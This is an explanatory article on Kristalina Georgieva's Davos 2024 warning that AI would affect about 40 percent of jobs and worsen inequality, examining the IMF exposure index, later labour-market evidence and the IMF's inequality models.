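# Kristalina Georgieva's remarks on AI and inequality at Davos 2024

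## What Georgieva said, and what others said about AI at Davos 2024

Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist, has been managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since 2019. The IMF, which has about 190 member countries, lends to governments in financial trouble, monitors the world economy and advises its members on economic policy. In January 2024 Georgieva warned that artificial intelligence (AI) would affect almost 40 percent of the world's jobs and probably widen inequality. She called on governments to retrain workers and set up social safety nets, such as unemployment insurance, and she wanted particular help for low-income countries.

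The warning came on the eve of the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that brings politicians, executives and academics to the ski resort of Davos each January. The 2024 meeting ran from 15 to 19 January under the title "Rebuilding Trust". OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was just over a year old, and the organisers had chosen AI as one of the meeting's four themes, according to *AI*, a guide to the sessions by Pomeroy and Myers (2024).

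Georgieva's figures came from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a study by IMF staff economists of how AI might affect workers in rich and poor countries. The IMF released it on 14 January as a Staff Discussion Note, a type of paper it uses to invite comment and debate. A disclaimer says the views in the note are those of its authors, not of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management, so the 40 percent is not an official IMF forecast. But Georgieva heads that management, and she gave the study more authority by basing a signed article on it. *Gen-AI* says in its abstract that earnings inequality "may increase" if AI strongly complements high-income workers, that returns to capital will increase wealth inequality, and that most workers' incomes could still surge if productivity rises enough. Georgieva reduced these findings to a single forecast that overall inequality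 would likely get worse.

### Before the meeting

Before the meeting began, Georgieva had given an interview in Washington and written her best-known sentence on the subject. In AFP's *IMF chief says AI holds risks, 'tremendous opportunity' for global economy*, she said that AI would affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and around 40 percent globally, with the most skilled jobs affected most. A Voice of America (2024) photo caption under the same headline dates the interview to 10 January.

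Georgieva's tone with AFP was more hopeful than the later headlines suggest. She said AI might eliminate a job altogether, which was "not good", or make the worker more productive and better paid. She called the technology both "a little scary" and "a tremendous opportunity for everyone". Slow growth seemed to trouble her more. The IMF expected it to last several more years, and she said of a boost to productivity, "God, how much we need it."

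Georgieva (2024) gave a fuller statement on Sunday 14 January in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, a post on the IMF's blog that presented the staff note's findings. She wrote that almost 40 percent of global employment is exposed to AI. A job is exposed if what AI can do overlaps with the abilities the job requires, whether AI would help the worker or replace them. The share is about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. In advanced economies, roughly half of the exposed jobs may gain from AI. In the other half, AI may take over key tasks, and employers may then pay less and hire fewer people. "In the most extreme cases," Georgieva wrote, "some of these jobs may disappear."

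Georgieva then gave two reasons to expect wider gaps within countries. AI may mostly assist people who already earn well, which would raise their pay further, and firms that adopt it will probably earn higher returns for their owners, who also tend to be well off. In the passage newspapers quoted most, she wrote, "In most scenarios, AI will likely worsen overall inequality," and called this "a troubling trend" that policymakers had to address to keep the technology from "further stoking social tensions". She recommended safety nets and retraining. She had conceded at the start of the post that AI's net effect was "difficult to foresee", and at the end she insisted that governments could still steer the outcome. The news agency IPS reprinted the full text as *AI Will Transform the Global Economy*.

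Others reported Georgieva's warning in stronger terms than she had used. CNN reported on the Monday that she had warned of a greater chance of "social unrest", particularly if younger workers took to AI while senior colleagues struggled. Her post has no such passage. She wrote that younger workers may find AI easier to exploit and that older ones could struggle to adapt, but she did not connect this with unrest, and her phrase "social tensions" is milder. Two days later António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, told the Davos audience that the IMF had just warned that AI was "very likely" to worsen global inequality, according to the text of his speech in the United Nations' *The Secretary General* (2024). Georgieva had written that AI would "likely" worsen inequality in "most scenarios".

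### In Davos

On Tuesday 16 January Georgieva spoke at Bloomberg House, five minutes' walk from the Forum's Congress Centre. Bloomberg's programme (2024) lists her in conversation with the television anchor Lisa Abramowicz at 8:10 a.m., followed on the same stage by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Bloomberg's account of her appearance, published in The Financial Gazette as *IMF’s Georgieva sees global growth aided by 2023 tail winds* (2024), covers growth, Donald Trump's victory in Iowa, China's property market and Argentina's budget, but does not mention AI.

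According to Business Insider's *AI will be bad news for plenty of workers, warns IMF chief* (2024), however, Georgieva told Bloomberg TV that day that AI would affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies "over a foreseeable future". She said lucky workers would become more productive, enjoy their jobs more and very likely earn more, but "If you're unlucky, your job is gone." Both articles have her describing the world economy as "remarkably resilient" and expecting a soft landing for the United States, so they almost certainly report the same conversation.

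Business Insider quoted Georgieva as saying that there is "no social safety net" for the unlucky group, who are "going to be in trouble". This would be wrong as a description of advanced economies, since nearly all of them pay some form of unemployment benefit. She may well have meant that workers will be in trouble where no safety net exists, because that is how she put it in her other Davos interview.

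That interview is the fullest record of what Georgieva said about AI at the meeting. Linda Lacina, host of the podcast *Meet the Leader*, interviewed her in the Congress Centre, and the World Economic Forum (2024) published the transcript as an episode of the podcast. Georgieva listed three risks. The first was lack of preparation. She said AI "is already upon us and yet we don't even understand the impact" on labour markets, or what to do to get ready. She was still making this complaint at Davos two years later, when Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that AI was transforming the world "faster than we are getting a handle on". The second risk was inequality. The third was disinformation, which already worried people at Davos and which unchecked AI could make "much, much worse". Her blog post does not mention disinformation.

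In the interview, Georgieva spoke more bluntly about jobs than she had in her post. She said some jobs would become more productive and pay better, and capital would earn more, "but many jobs would evaporate", or would pay so little that they made people's lives harder. In the post she had written that "some" jobs "may" disappear, and only in extreme cases. The exposure figures don't justify the change, because they count the jobs that AI may improve together with those it may destroy. She was probably speaking loosely. Her claim about inequality itself was milder in the interview than in the post. She had written that AI would worsen inequality in most scenarios, but in the interview she said inequality would get worse if governments failed to provide social protection, retraining and policies to help people adapt. The phrase about evaporating jobs, read alone, makes her sound more fatalistic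 than she was.

Georgieva then described three opportunities. AI could raise productivity in a world economy that she expected to grow by about 3 percent a year, compared with an average of 3.8 percent in the decade before the pandemic. It could also improve the quality of many jobs, as she thought it already had in medicine and education. And if governments distributed the gains properly, everyone could be better off.

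Georgieva had a different worry about poor countries, where AI would affect only about 26 percent of jobs because fewer jobs there consist of mental work. She called this "possibly an opportunity lost". The gap between rich and poor countries had been growing since the pandemic, and she thought this divergence "undermines global security". She was therefore asking rich countries to care about it for their own sake as well.

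When Lacina asked what kept her up at night, given all these risks, Georgieva did not mention AI. She answered "the unthinkable", and gave as examples the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sudden end of low inflation. She drew hope from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* that within a hundred years the world economy would expand enormously and technology would improve people's lives. Keynes had rejected two sorts of pessimist, reactionaries who were afraid to change anything and revolutionaries who wanted to tear everything down. Georgieva saw both at work in 2024 and called herself "a diehard optimist". Keynes is an odd source of hope about AI, because the same essay describes "technological unemployment", which occurs when machines save labour faster than the economy finds new uses for it.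 He thought this phase would pass, but Georgieva left it out, although it is the part of the essay closest to her own worry. His forecast also concerned how rich the world would become, rather than how that wealth would be distributed.

### Jobs and pay

Georgieva's deputy, Gita Gopinath, also cited the staff note at Davos, in a session on banking. Whiting (2024) collected her remarks with those of nine other leaders in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*. Gopinath said that 40 percent of the global workforce was exposed to AI but immediately added, "that doesn't mean it's a bad thing". She said about half of those workers would benefit, and the other half would have "a hard time", with lower wages or displacement. Georgieva's blog post had given this split for advanced economies only. Gopinath had reason to distinguish exposure from harm. In *Different views*, a column from that week,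 Ivison wrote that 40 percent of jobs worldwide "could be adversely impacted", which counts the jobs AI might improve as jobs harmed.

Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, did not believe that AI would cause "an employment apocalypse". Georgieva had not predicted one either. Houngbo expected millions of jobs to disappear and millions of new ones to appear, with the larger change coming within existing jobs. Like Georgieva, he wanted workers to be retrained. The main difference was that he focused on the total number of jobs, while she focused on the people who would lose out.

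Hadi Partovi, the founder of Code.org, which promotes computer science education, argued that people would lose their jobs more often "to somebody else who knows how to use AI" than to a machine. Georgieva's post had described much the same split between workers who can harness AI and those who fall behind. Partovi meant his point as an argument for teaching everyone to use the tools, but the prospect he described is not obviously gentler than hers. If a worker with AI can do two or three times as much, as he supposed, an employer needs fewer workers unless demand for the work also grows.

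The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more encouraging. *Growth and Jobs at Davos 2024* (Chhabria and Whiting, 2024) reports that he pointed to call centres, where AI could make workers both more productive and more satisfied. Georgieva had also noted in her post that AI can help less experienced workers improve more quickly.

The clearest disagreement came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who appeared at Bloomberg House a few hours after Georgieva. Tangermann, writing for Futurism, quotes him as saying that AI that could match human abilities would change the world, and jobs, "much less than we all think". Ivison reports that on a panel with Nadella, Altman called AI an "incredible tool for productivity" and said that "it's not yet replacing jobs". Georgieva could have accepted the remark about replacing jobs, since she was talking about the coming years, but hardly the prediction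 that AI would change jobs so little. Altman also told the panel that accounts of technological revolutions from people living through them "are always wrong", which would apply to his own forecast as well as the IMF's. Elsewhere at the meeting, he did foresee a broad change in people's work. The World Economic Forum (2024) quotes him as expecting everyone's job to become a little more like his own, with people working at a higher "level of abstraction" and making decisions about what should happen.

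The accounting firm PwC released its annual survey of chief executives as the meeting opened. One in four of the 4,702 respondents said they planned to cut headcount by at least 5 percent in 2024 because of generative AI, according to PwC's *Gen AI is a tool for growth, not just efficiency* (2024). Chief executives in media and entertainment, banking and insurance were the most likely to expect cuts, while those in technology were far less likely to plan them than executives in other industries. Companies do not always carry out such plans, but the answers fit Georgieva's warning better than Altman's reassurance.

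That same Monday the charity Oxfam published *Inequality Inc.*, a report on wealth and corporate power. Oxfam said the world's five richest men had more than doubled their fortunes since 2020, from $405 billion to $869 billion, while nearly five billion people had become poorer. It called for permanent taxes on wealth and excess profits and the break-up of monopolies, whereas Georgieva called for safety nets and retraining. Her proposals would help people who lose wages but would not change who owns capital, even though she had named rising returns to capital as one of the two ways AI could widen inequality.

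### Access for poorer countries

Several others shared Georgieva's concern about the gap between countries. She had told AFP that low-income countries needed help "to move faster" to take advantage of AI's opportunities. Guterres, who cited Oxfam's figures and the IMF's warning, asked for "a systematic effort to increase access to AI" for developing economies. Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, feared that AI "could become a driver of inequality" because many countries lack the resources to use it. In Davos he launched an international network to develop and test AI models for humanitarian work and the United Nations' development goals. Li Qiang, the premier of China, said that AI should benefit "the overwhelming majority of mankind" and not a small group, according to an AFP report carried by the Business Recorder.

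Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, was more upbeat about AI in the Global South than most others who spoke about it. Whiting reports her as saying that AI was more of an opportunity than a challenge for these countries, provided that governments dealt with digital literacy and the cost of devices. Like Georgieva, who spoke of "opportunity lost", she thought the danger for poor countries lay in missing out on AI.

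### Safety, and the risks Georgieva left out

Much of the week's discussion of AI concerned how to control it. AFP (2024) described the mood as more sober than the feverish excitement of 2023, with people now asking how the world could benefit from AI while limiting its risks. Altman admitted to "our own nervousness" but said the only way to manage it was to put the technology in people's hands and correct course step by step. Nadella wanted developers to think about unintended consequences from the start, and doubted that the world would still accept products whose makers had not considered "safety, equity and trust".

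Georgieva's position was closest to that of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who also worried more about moving too slowly on AI than about the technology itself. In *Ursula von der Leyen's speech to Davos in full*, von der Leyen (2024) began with disinformation, which the Forum's survey of global risks had ranked as the top risk for the next two years. She then called herself "a tech optimist", said that "Europe must up its game" in adopting AI, and defended the European Union's AI Act as a law that builds trust by regulating high-risk uses. Georgieva gave advanced economies almost the same advice, to press ahead with innovation and adoption while developing strong regulation.

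Chinese Premier Li Qiang, by contrast, said that humans must control machines and not the reverse, and that there had to be a red line that AI development must not cross, according to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). He probably made these remarks while taking questions on stage, a session reported in Trivium China's *LQ on AI at WEF* (2024). Several accounts place them in his formal address, but the published text, *Davos 2024* (Li, 2024), mentions AI only in a list of new technologies that Chinese firms were applying faster.

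Guterres went further, citing "serious, even existential threats" from climate change and from the "runaway development" of AI without guard rails. In the press coverage of Altman's visit, *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better* (Hetzner, 2024) also mentions catastrophe, in the form of a potential "Hiroshima moment". Georgieva raised nothing of this kind in the blog post, the AFP story or the Forum interview, which is not surprising given her office. Her post does recommend "a safe and responsible AI environment", but as a way of keeping public trust, and she did not discuss people losing control of AI systems.

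Georgieva's silence on finance is harder to explain, because financial crises are central to the IMF's work and a bad one can leave many people unemployed even if AI replaces none of them. In the session on banking, Gopinath asked what would happen if every bank came to rely on the same AI technology. Banks might then buy and sell in step, which she called "supercharged herding behaviour", and automated systems might amplify one another's swings in sentiment until credit booms and busts grew much larger. She did not think this was imminent, but the IMF was watching it.

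## What "40 percent of jobs" means

Georgieva's figure of almost 40 percent is the share of the world's workers in occupations that score above the median on an index of exposure to AI. It is not an estimate of how many jobs AI will destroy, and it has no timeframe.

### How the IMF's economists reached the figure

Felten, Raj and Seamans, three researchers at American universities, published the index in 2021. They took 10 applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity, and estimated how much each application overlaps with each ability. They then weighted the abilities by how important and complex they are in each occupation. Jobs that consist mainly of reading and reasoning score higher than jobs that depend on strength or dexterity.

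In *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023), Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues tried to separate the jobs AI might improve from those it might take over. They added a score for complementarity, the likelihood that AI will assist workers in an exposed occupation. The five researchers, who all later helped write the staff note, gave higher scores to occupations in which mistakes have grave consequences, such as flying aircraft or diagnosing disease, because they thought society would not leave such decisions to AI alone. They also gave higher scores to occupations that require long training, reasoning that highly trained people may find it easier to add AI to their skills. They acknowledge that they used their own judgement to choose the relevant features of work.

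Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed to AI because they work largely with text, which AI handles well. But Cazzaniga and colleagues expect AI to make judges more productive, because society is unlikely to let it issue rulings unsupervised. Clerical workers have much less of this protection and run a greater risk of losing their jobs.

The staff note splits occupations at the median of each score. Surgeons, lawyers and judges have high exposure and high complementarity, while telemarketers have high exposure and low complementarity. Dishwashers are in the low-exposure group, which the note does not divide further because complementarity matters little when exposure is low. The economists then used ILO employment data to find how many people work in each group. They give the number of countries as 142, but their annex lists only 125 for the comparison of rich and poor countries.

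| Country group | Exposed jobs, as % of employment | High complementarity | Low complementarity | Low-complementarity jobs, as % of exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 | 27 | 33 | 55 |
| Emerging markets | 40 | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 8 | 18 | 69 |

The last column comes from dividing figures in the other columns. Georgieva slightly exaggerated when she said "roughly half" of exposed jobs in advanced economies, since the share is 45 percent. In low-income countries it is 31 percent. The worldwide share must fall between these two numbers, so Gopinath overstated it when she applied the same split to all exposed workers.

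Exposure also varies widely within such large groups of countries. Among low-income countries, it ranges from about 4 to 46 percent of employment. The global comparison relies on only 72 broad groups of occupations. The ILO's classification puts judges in the same broad group as translators, whose work AI can take over much more easily. The economists repeated the analysis with more than 400 occupations for a few countries with better data. They found that almost 70 percent of British jobs and 60 percent of American ones were exposed, split about equally between high and low complementarity. The rich-country figures therefore don't seem to depend much on the broad categories.

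### Why it is not a forecast of job losses

Because the cut-off is the median, about half of all occupations count as highly exposed, whatever AI can do. The 40 percent is the share of workers in those occupations. Cazzaniga and colleagues point out that the scores are relative, so a score shows only that one occupation is more exposed than another. But they also describe low-exposure occupations as having "minimal or no potential for AI application", which a below-median score cannot establish.

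The calculation also assumes that each occupation will keep its present tasks, that each industry will keep its present size, and that everyone in an occupation will fare alike. It leaves out how fast firms will adopt AI, what adoption will cost them, and whether higher productivity will create demand for other workers. Cazzaniga and colleagues therefore consider their results more relevant to the short and medium term. A forecast of job losses would have to estimate all these factors.

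News outlets have often blurred the distinction. The headline of CNN's *‘Jobs may disappear’* (2024) put those words beside the 40 percent figure, although Georgieva was referring only to extreme cases in rich countries. An October 2026 story in the Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust, carried by allAfrica (2026), appeared under the headline "Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs", which applies the rich-country figure to the whole world. The story's first sentence gives the correct 40 percent.

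Georgieva has added to the confusion. That month, according to Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI Tsunami hitting jobs* (2026), she said the IMF expected about 40 percent of jobs to be augmented, downgraded or eliminated over time. She rightly includes jobs that AI will improve, but she treats every exposed job as certain to change, which the staff note does not show.

### Why the figure has not risen

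Georgieva was still citing the 40 and 60 percent figures two years after her first warning. Bove (2026) reports in *‘Wake up, AI is for real.’* that she used them in Davos in January 2026, and she repeated them that October in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, a post on the IMF's blog (Georgieva, 2026). AI had improved enormously in the meantime, so the unchanged figures may look like a mistake or like evidence that AI's reach had stopped growing.

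The October post links to the staff note of January 2024, so Georgieva was quoting the old estimate. A new calculation would probably have given much the same answer, because an occupation counts as exposed when its score is above the median. If all 10 applications in the index came to overlap twice as much with every human ability, each occupation's score would double, but so would the median, and the same occupations would lie above it. The share can change only if workers move between occupations or if AI advances unevenly enough to change the ranking of occupations. The index is therefore useful for comparing countries and occupations at one moment, but it can't track the progress of AI.

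The ILO has developed a measure that could do so. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses this index, which starts from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's national classification of occupations. To build it, researchers surveyed 1,640 workers, consulted experts and used an AI model to score how feasible it is to automate each task with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They then looked at each occupation's average score and how widely its scores varied. If nearly all of a job's tasks score high, AI may be able to take over most of it. If the scores vary widely, people will probably still have to do part of the work.

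On this measure, about 32 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 15 percent in low-income countries are exposed. These shares are a little over half of the IMF's, but the two teams do not necessarily disagree about AI. The ILO measure covers only generative AI and is based on whether it can do a task at all, while the IMF ranked occupations against one another. Gmyrek and colleagues also cite a review of twelve exposure studies whose scores varied widely with the data and definitions used, so no single percentage, including Georgieva's, deserves much trust out of context.

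The newer research also suggests her 26 percent for low-income countries is too high. The staff note assumes that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in developing countries do much less of the non-routine analytical work that generative AI mainly affects, even in occupations that count as highly exposed. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), a working paper based on similar data, reaches the same conclusion. It also finds that exposure rose in rich countries between two rounds of an international skills survey, mainly because tasks changed within occupations. The IMF's method would not detect such a rise because it treats each occupation's tasks as fixed.

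### Will people go on supervising AI?

The more hopeful half of Georgieva's claim depends on people not allowing AI to act unsupervised in certain jobs. Pizzinelli and colleagues warned in 2023 that as AI became more accurate and gained people's trust, it might replace human work even in highly skilled and responsible occupations, and that their measure might then apply less. Cazzaniga and colleagues added that poor countries with few doctors might welcome medical advice from AI sooner than rich ones.

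In 2023 one could argue that a professional had to check AI's work at every step because it made too many mistakes. That part of the premise looked weaker by 2026, because AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, had progressed from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a day. The IMF described the change this way in its October outlook for Asia, according to *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, a Korean article about that report (Lee, 2026).

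The argument based on authority has held up better. A program that can draft a sound judgment still has no authority to send anyone to prison, and a patient may want a doctor who can be held responsible. So the premise is fairly safe for judges and surgeons. It is much less safe for occupations that score high on complementarity largely because they take years to learn, since a skill that is hard for people to acquire is not necessarily hard to automate.

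Supervision does not guarantee jobs either. Cazzaniga and colleagues concede in a footnote that higher productivity could reduce demand for some of the occupations they class as complementary. Elsewhere they say that workers who lack AI skills may lose out in any of these occupations. The 27 percent of rich-country jobs with high complementarity are best understood as jobs in which people will probably stay in charge, which does not mean that the people now doing them will gain.

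### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

In Davos in January 2026, Georgieva said AI was "like a tsunami hitting the labor market" for people new to the workforce, as Bove reports. In Bangkok on 12 October, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, she called it a "slow-moving tsunami". Three days later she wrote in her blog post that it was too early to predict the toll on employment and that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market".

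These remarks are hard to reconcile unless AI has yet to affect jobs, or has affected only a group too small to change the totals. The evidence gives some support to the second explanation.

The same blog post cites new IMF research on Asia and the Pacific and says that employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI. Lee explains that IMF economists collected about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 economies, up to April 2026, and compared more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month. They used the exposure measure from Pizzinelli and colleagues and allowed for whether a job could be done from home. Demand for the two groups had moved almost together until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2024 and 2025, demand for the more exposed occupations fell behind by nearly 10 percent.

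Georgieva's summary omits that the one-tenth figure is a gap between exposed jobs and other jobs. Advertisements for exposed jobs did not necessarily fall by a tenth, and could even have increased if those for other jobs increased faster. The finding does show that the exposure index has some predictive value, since hiring was weaker in the occupations it ranks as more exposed.

According to Lee, the gap opened at about the time AI could handle hour-long tasks and did not widen further once AI could handle day-long ones. The IMF concluded that AI was changing work more than eliminating it. That conclusion is encouraging but may be premature. Only about 6 percent of the firms were asking for AI skills, which suggests that most had not yet reorganised their work around AI. Employers may take years to act on what the agents of 2026 can do.

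In the United States, the clearest effects are on young workers. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, summarised by Gmyrek and colleagues, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 percent relative to their peers in less exposed ones. The result held after the researchers controlled for conditions at each firm, so a bad year at a few large employers probably doesn't explain it. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI is more likely to automate work than to assist with it, and there was little sign of a similar fall in pay.

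Studies of job postings had similar results. Demirci and colleagues, also cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, found that postings for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to postings for manual work. Teutloff and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, demand fell sharply for writers and translators but grew in occupations that complement AI or have little to do with it. This supports the distinction between complementarity and replacement, whether or not the IMF drew the line in the right place.

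Broader figures for young graduates are less dramatic. *Human Resources Director*, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts unemployment among recent American graduates at about 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, little changed. The share in jobs that do not usually require a degree rose slightly, to about 42 percent. In Singapore, the share of new graduates who found full-time work fell from 79.4 percent in 2024 to 74.4 percent in 2025, according to *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* (Fore, 2026). The country's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, said in Bangkok that demand for graduates in their first jobs was falling most clearly in the sectors most exposed to AI. These figures cover all graduates and cannot by themselves separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy.

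Layoffs have been a small part of AI's effect on jobs. American employers cited AI as a factor in nearly 55,000 job cuts in 2025, according to a count by the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Bove reports. That is roughly one job in 3,000 in a country with about 160 million workers. The count is uncertain, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it leaves posts unfilled. If employers adjust mainly by hiring fewer beginners, as the American research suggests, most of the effect won't show up in layoffs.

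In research published in January 2026, the IMF also found that after five years, employment in occupations vulnerable to AI was 3.6 percent lower in regions with strong demand for AI skills than in regions with weaker demand, according to Human Resources Director. Those five years must have begun before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI cannot explain the whole difference.

In Bangkok, Georgieva asked her audience to "burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people". Fore quotes her as saying that AI was shifting demand instead, though she added that this might change. The Asian data support her claim about demand, but they also show that workers had not moved with that shift. Lee reports that only about 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, and the IMF found no sign that they were moving from more exposed occupations to less exposed ones.

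## Whether AI widens inequality within countries

Georgieva said that AI will likely worsen inequality "in most scenarios". She argued that AI will raise high earners' pay the most if it strongly complements them, and that it will raise the returns on the capital they own. Her conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that governments will not tax or spend enough to cancel these effects.

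"Overall inequality" is ambiguous because it can refer to gaps in what people earn from work (labour income), what they earn from assets such as shares and property (capital income), or how much they own (wealth). In the IMF's research, these gaps sometimes move in opposite directions.

### The model and its three scenarios

The claim comes from a model of the British economy in the staff note. Cazzaniga and colleagues chose Britain because AI exposure there is high. They used survey data on the earnings, wealth and occupations of workers at each income level. They assumed that firms would adopt AI to its full potential and that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, would fall by 5.5 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2014.

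Three of the note's authors later published the model in full. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, give the pay of each group of workers as

wage = (1 − α) × (η / l) × Y

Here α is the share of the group's tasks that machines and software do, η is the group's weight in the economy's output, l is the labour it supplies, and Y is total output. AI lowers pay by taking over tasks, which raises α, but it also makes the economy more productive, which raises Y. For example, if people's share of the tasks falls from 60 to 54 percent, pay falls by a tenth, and a 10 percent rise in output almost makes up for it.

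Complementarity works through η. When AI makes a group's remaining tasks more valuable, that group's weight rises, and other groups' weights fall because the weights must add up to one. In this model, complementarity helps some workers at the expense of others by construction.

Cazzaniga and colleagues ran three scenarios:

- **Low complementarity.** Output rises by almost 10 percent. Labour income inequality falls, because high earners do more of the work AI can take over. The top earners' total income still rises, thanks to their assets.
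- **High complementarity.** Output rises by about as much, but low earners lose 2 percent of their total income while top earners gain almost 8 percent.
- **High complementarity and high productivity.** Output rises by 16 percent and everyone gains, from 2 percent for low earners to almost 14 percent for top earners. The economists assumed that AI would add nearly 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of workers' productivity for ten years, which is at the low end of estimates from studies of firms.

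Wealth inequality rises in all three. The figures below illustrate the percentages using two imaginary workers, a low earner with a total income of £20,000 and a top earner with £100,000. They are not results from the note.

| | Lower income | Higher income | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £20,000 | £100,000 | 5.0 | £80,000 |
| High complementarity | £19,600 | £108,000 | 5.5 | £88,400 |
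| High complementarity and high productivity | £20,400 | £114,000 | 5.6 | £93,600 |

The gap is widest in the scenario where the poorer worker gains. Georgieva could therefore be right about inequality even if AI made nearly everyone richer, and poorer workers can't tell from her sentence alone whether to expect a loss.

### How much the scenarios can prove

Cazzaniga and colleagues did not estimate how likely any scenario was, although Georgieva's phrase "most scenarios" sounds like a statement about probability. Labour income inequality rises in two of their three main scenarios. They ran two more simulations in an annex. In one, AI displaces all workers equally and complements high earners, and labour income inequality rises. In the other, AI mainly displaces high earners and complements nobody. Labour income inequality then falls, and so does total income inequality, because richer workers'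 capital gains do not make up for their lost pay. This last result is an exception to Georgieva's claim but does not refute it, because she wrote "most" and not "all".

The scenarios' agreement on wealth is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all include the same fall in the labour share. If workers receive a smaller part of national income, owners of capital receive a larger part, and the richest own the most capital. The size of that fall, 5.5 points, is also questionable. Cazzaniga and colleagues base it on the whole historical decline, which they attribute mainly to the automation of routine work but also to trade, higher profit margins and weaker unions, so their figure for AI may include the effects of those other changes.

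The scenarios also leave out any change in taxes, benefits or property rights, so the absence of an offsetting policy is an assumption of the model, not a finding. In the high-productivity scenario of the illustration above, a transfer of £2,000 from the richer worker to the poorer one would restore the original ratio and still leave both better off than before AI. Real countries have many more low earners than top earners, so each rich person would have to transfer more, but the example shows why Georgieva could predict more inequality and still insist that governments had a choice.

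Britain may not be typical either, because in the staff note's data, complementarity levels off among the highest British earners but keeps rising with income in India and, to a lesser extent, the United States. High earners' pay might rise further above other workers' pay in those countries. In simulations of poorer economies, Cazzaniga and colleagues found that greater initial inequality made the wealth gap grow more but could make pay more equal. Lower exposure to AI weakened both effects.

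### What the full model found

Rockall and colleagues used a 2016 to 2020 survey of 28,588 British employees. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile were in occupations where AI could perform a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 100 if one person has everything. They also ran the model for the automation of 1980 to 2014, which mostly displaced low earners.

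| Simulation | Wage Gini, change in points | Wealth Gini, change in points | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1980 to 2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI, no complementarity | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity and extra productivity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +12.2% | +1.6% |
| AI when firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

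The full paper supports Georgieva on wealth but not on pay. Wage inequality falls in every AI simulation, though with complementarity it hardly changes. The staff note had found that labour income inequality rises when complementarity is high. The two versions probably differ in how strongly they assume AI will complement high earners, and nobody yet knows the right value. Rockall and colleagues write that wage inequality might not shrink at all.

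The main results do not include a Gini for total income, the measure closest to "overall inequality". But the highest earners' total income rises even without complementarity, because their gains in capital income exceed their lost wages. People with good salaries and few assets, such as a young lawyer who rents, are the most likely to fall behind. AI could narrow the gap between that lawyer and a cleaner while both fall further behind a large shareholder.

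The last row of the table partly addresses the objection that the economists assumed the fall in the labour share. For this row, they assumed that the cost of adopting AI would fall by 80 percent, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots had, and let firms decide how much AI to use. The labour share then falls by 10.2 points, almost twice the assumed fall, because firms save more by replacing highly paid workers than low-paid ones. Output rises by a fifth and the average wage hardly changes, so nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital.

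But the result for wealth depends on returns to capital staying high. In the long run, people might save and invest more until returns fell back. Rockall and colleagues prevent this by assuming that households sometimes lose all their assets. They admit this is unrealistic, but use it to represent real obstacles to building up capital, such as technology becoming obsolete and fortunes shrinking as they pass from parents to children.

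A more serious weakness of the findings on pay is that nobody in the model becomes unemployed. Workers lose tasks and some of their pay, but they keep their jobs and cannot change occupation. The model therefore leaves out the people Georgieva worried about most, those whose jobs disappear. If many people lost their entire income from work, labour income inequality could rise even though the model shows it falling. The model also leaves out new occupations, which might provide good jobs for some of the people who lost theirs.

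### Experience, education and age

The best-known evidence against the claim about pay comes from customer support. In a 2023 study cited by Cazzaniga and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity most among less experienced and less skilled agents and very little among the best ones.

This evidence does not contradict Georgieva, because it compares people doing the same job. AI could narrow the productivity gap between new and experienced call-centre agents and still raise lawyers' pay faster than either group's. Higher productivity also does not guarantee higher pay. The model treats everyone in an occupation alike, so it cannot show whether gaps within an occupation narrow or widen. They could widen if firms that use AI well pay more than their competitors.

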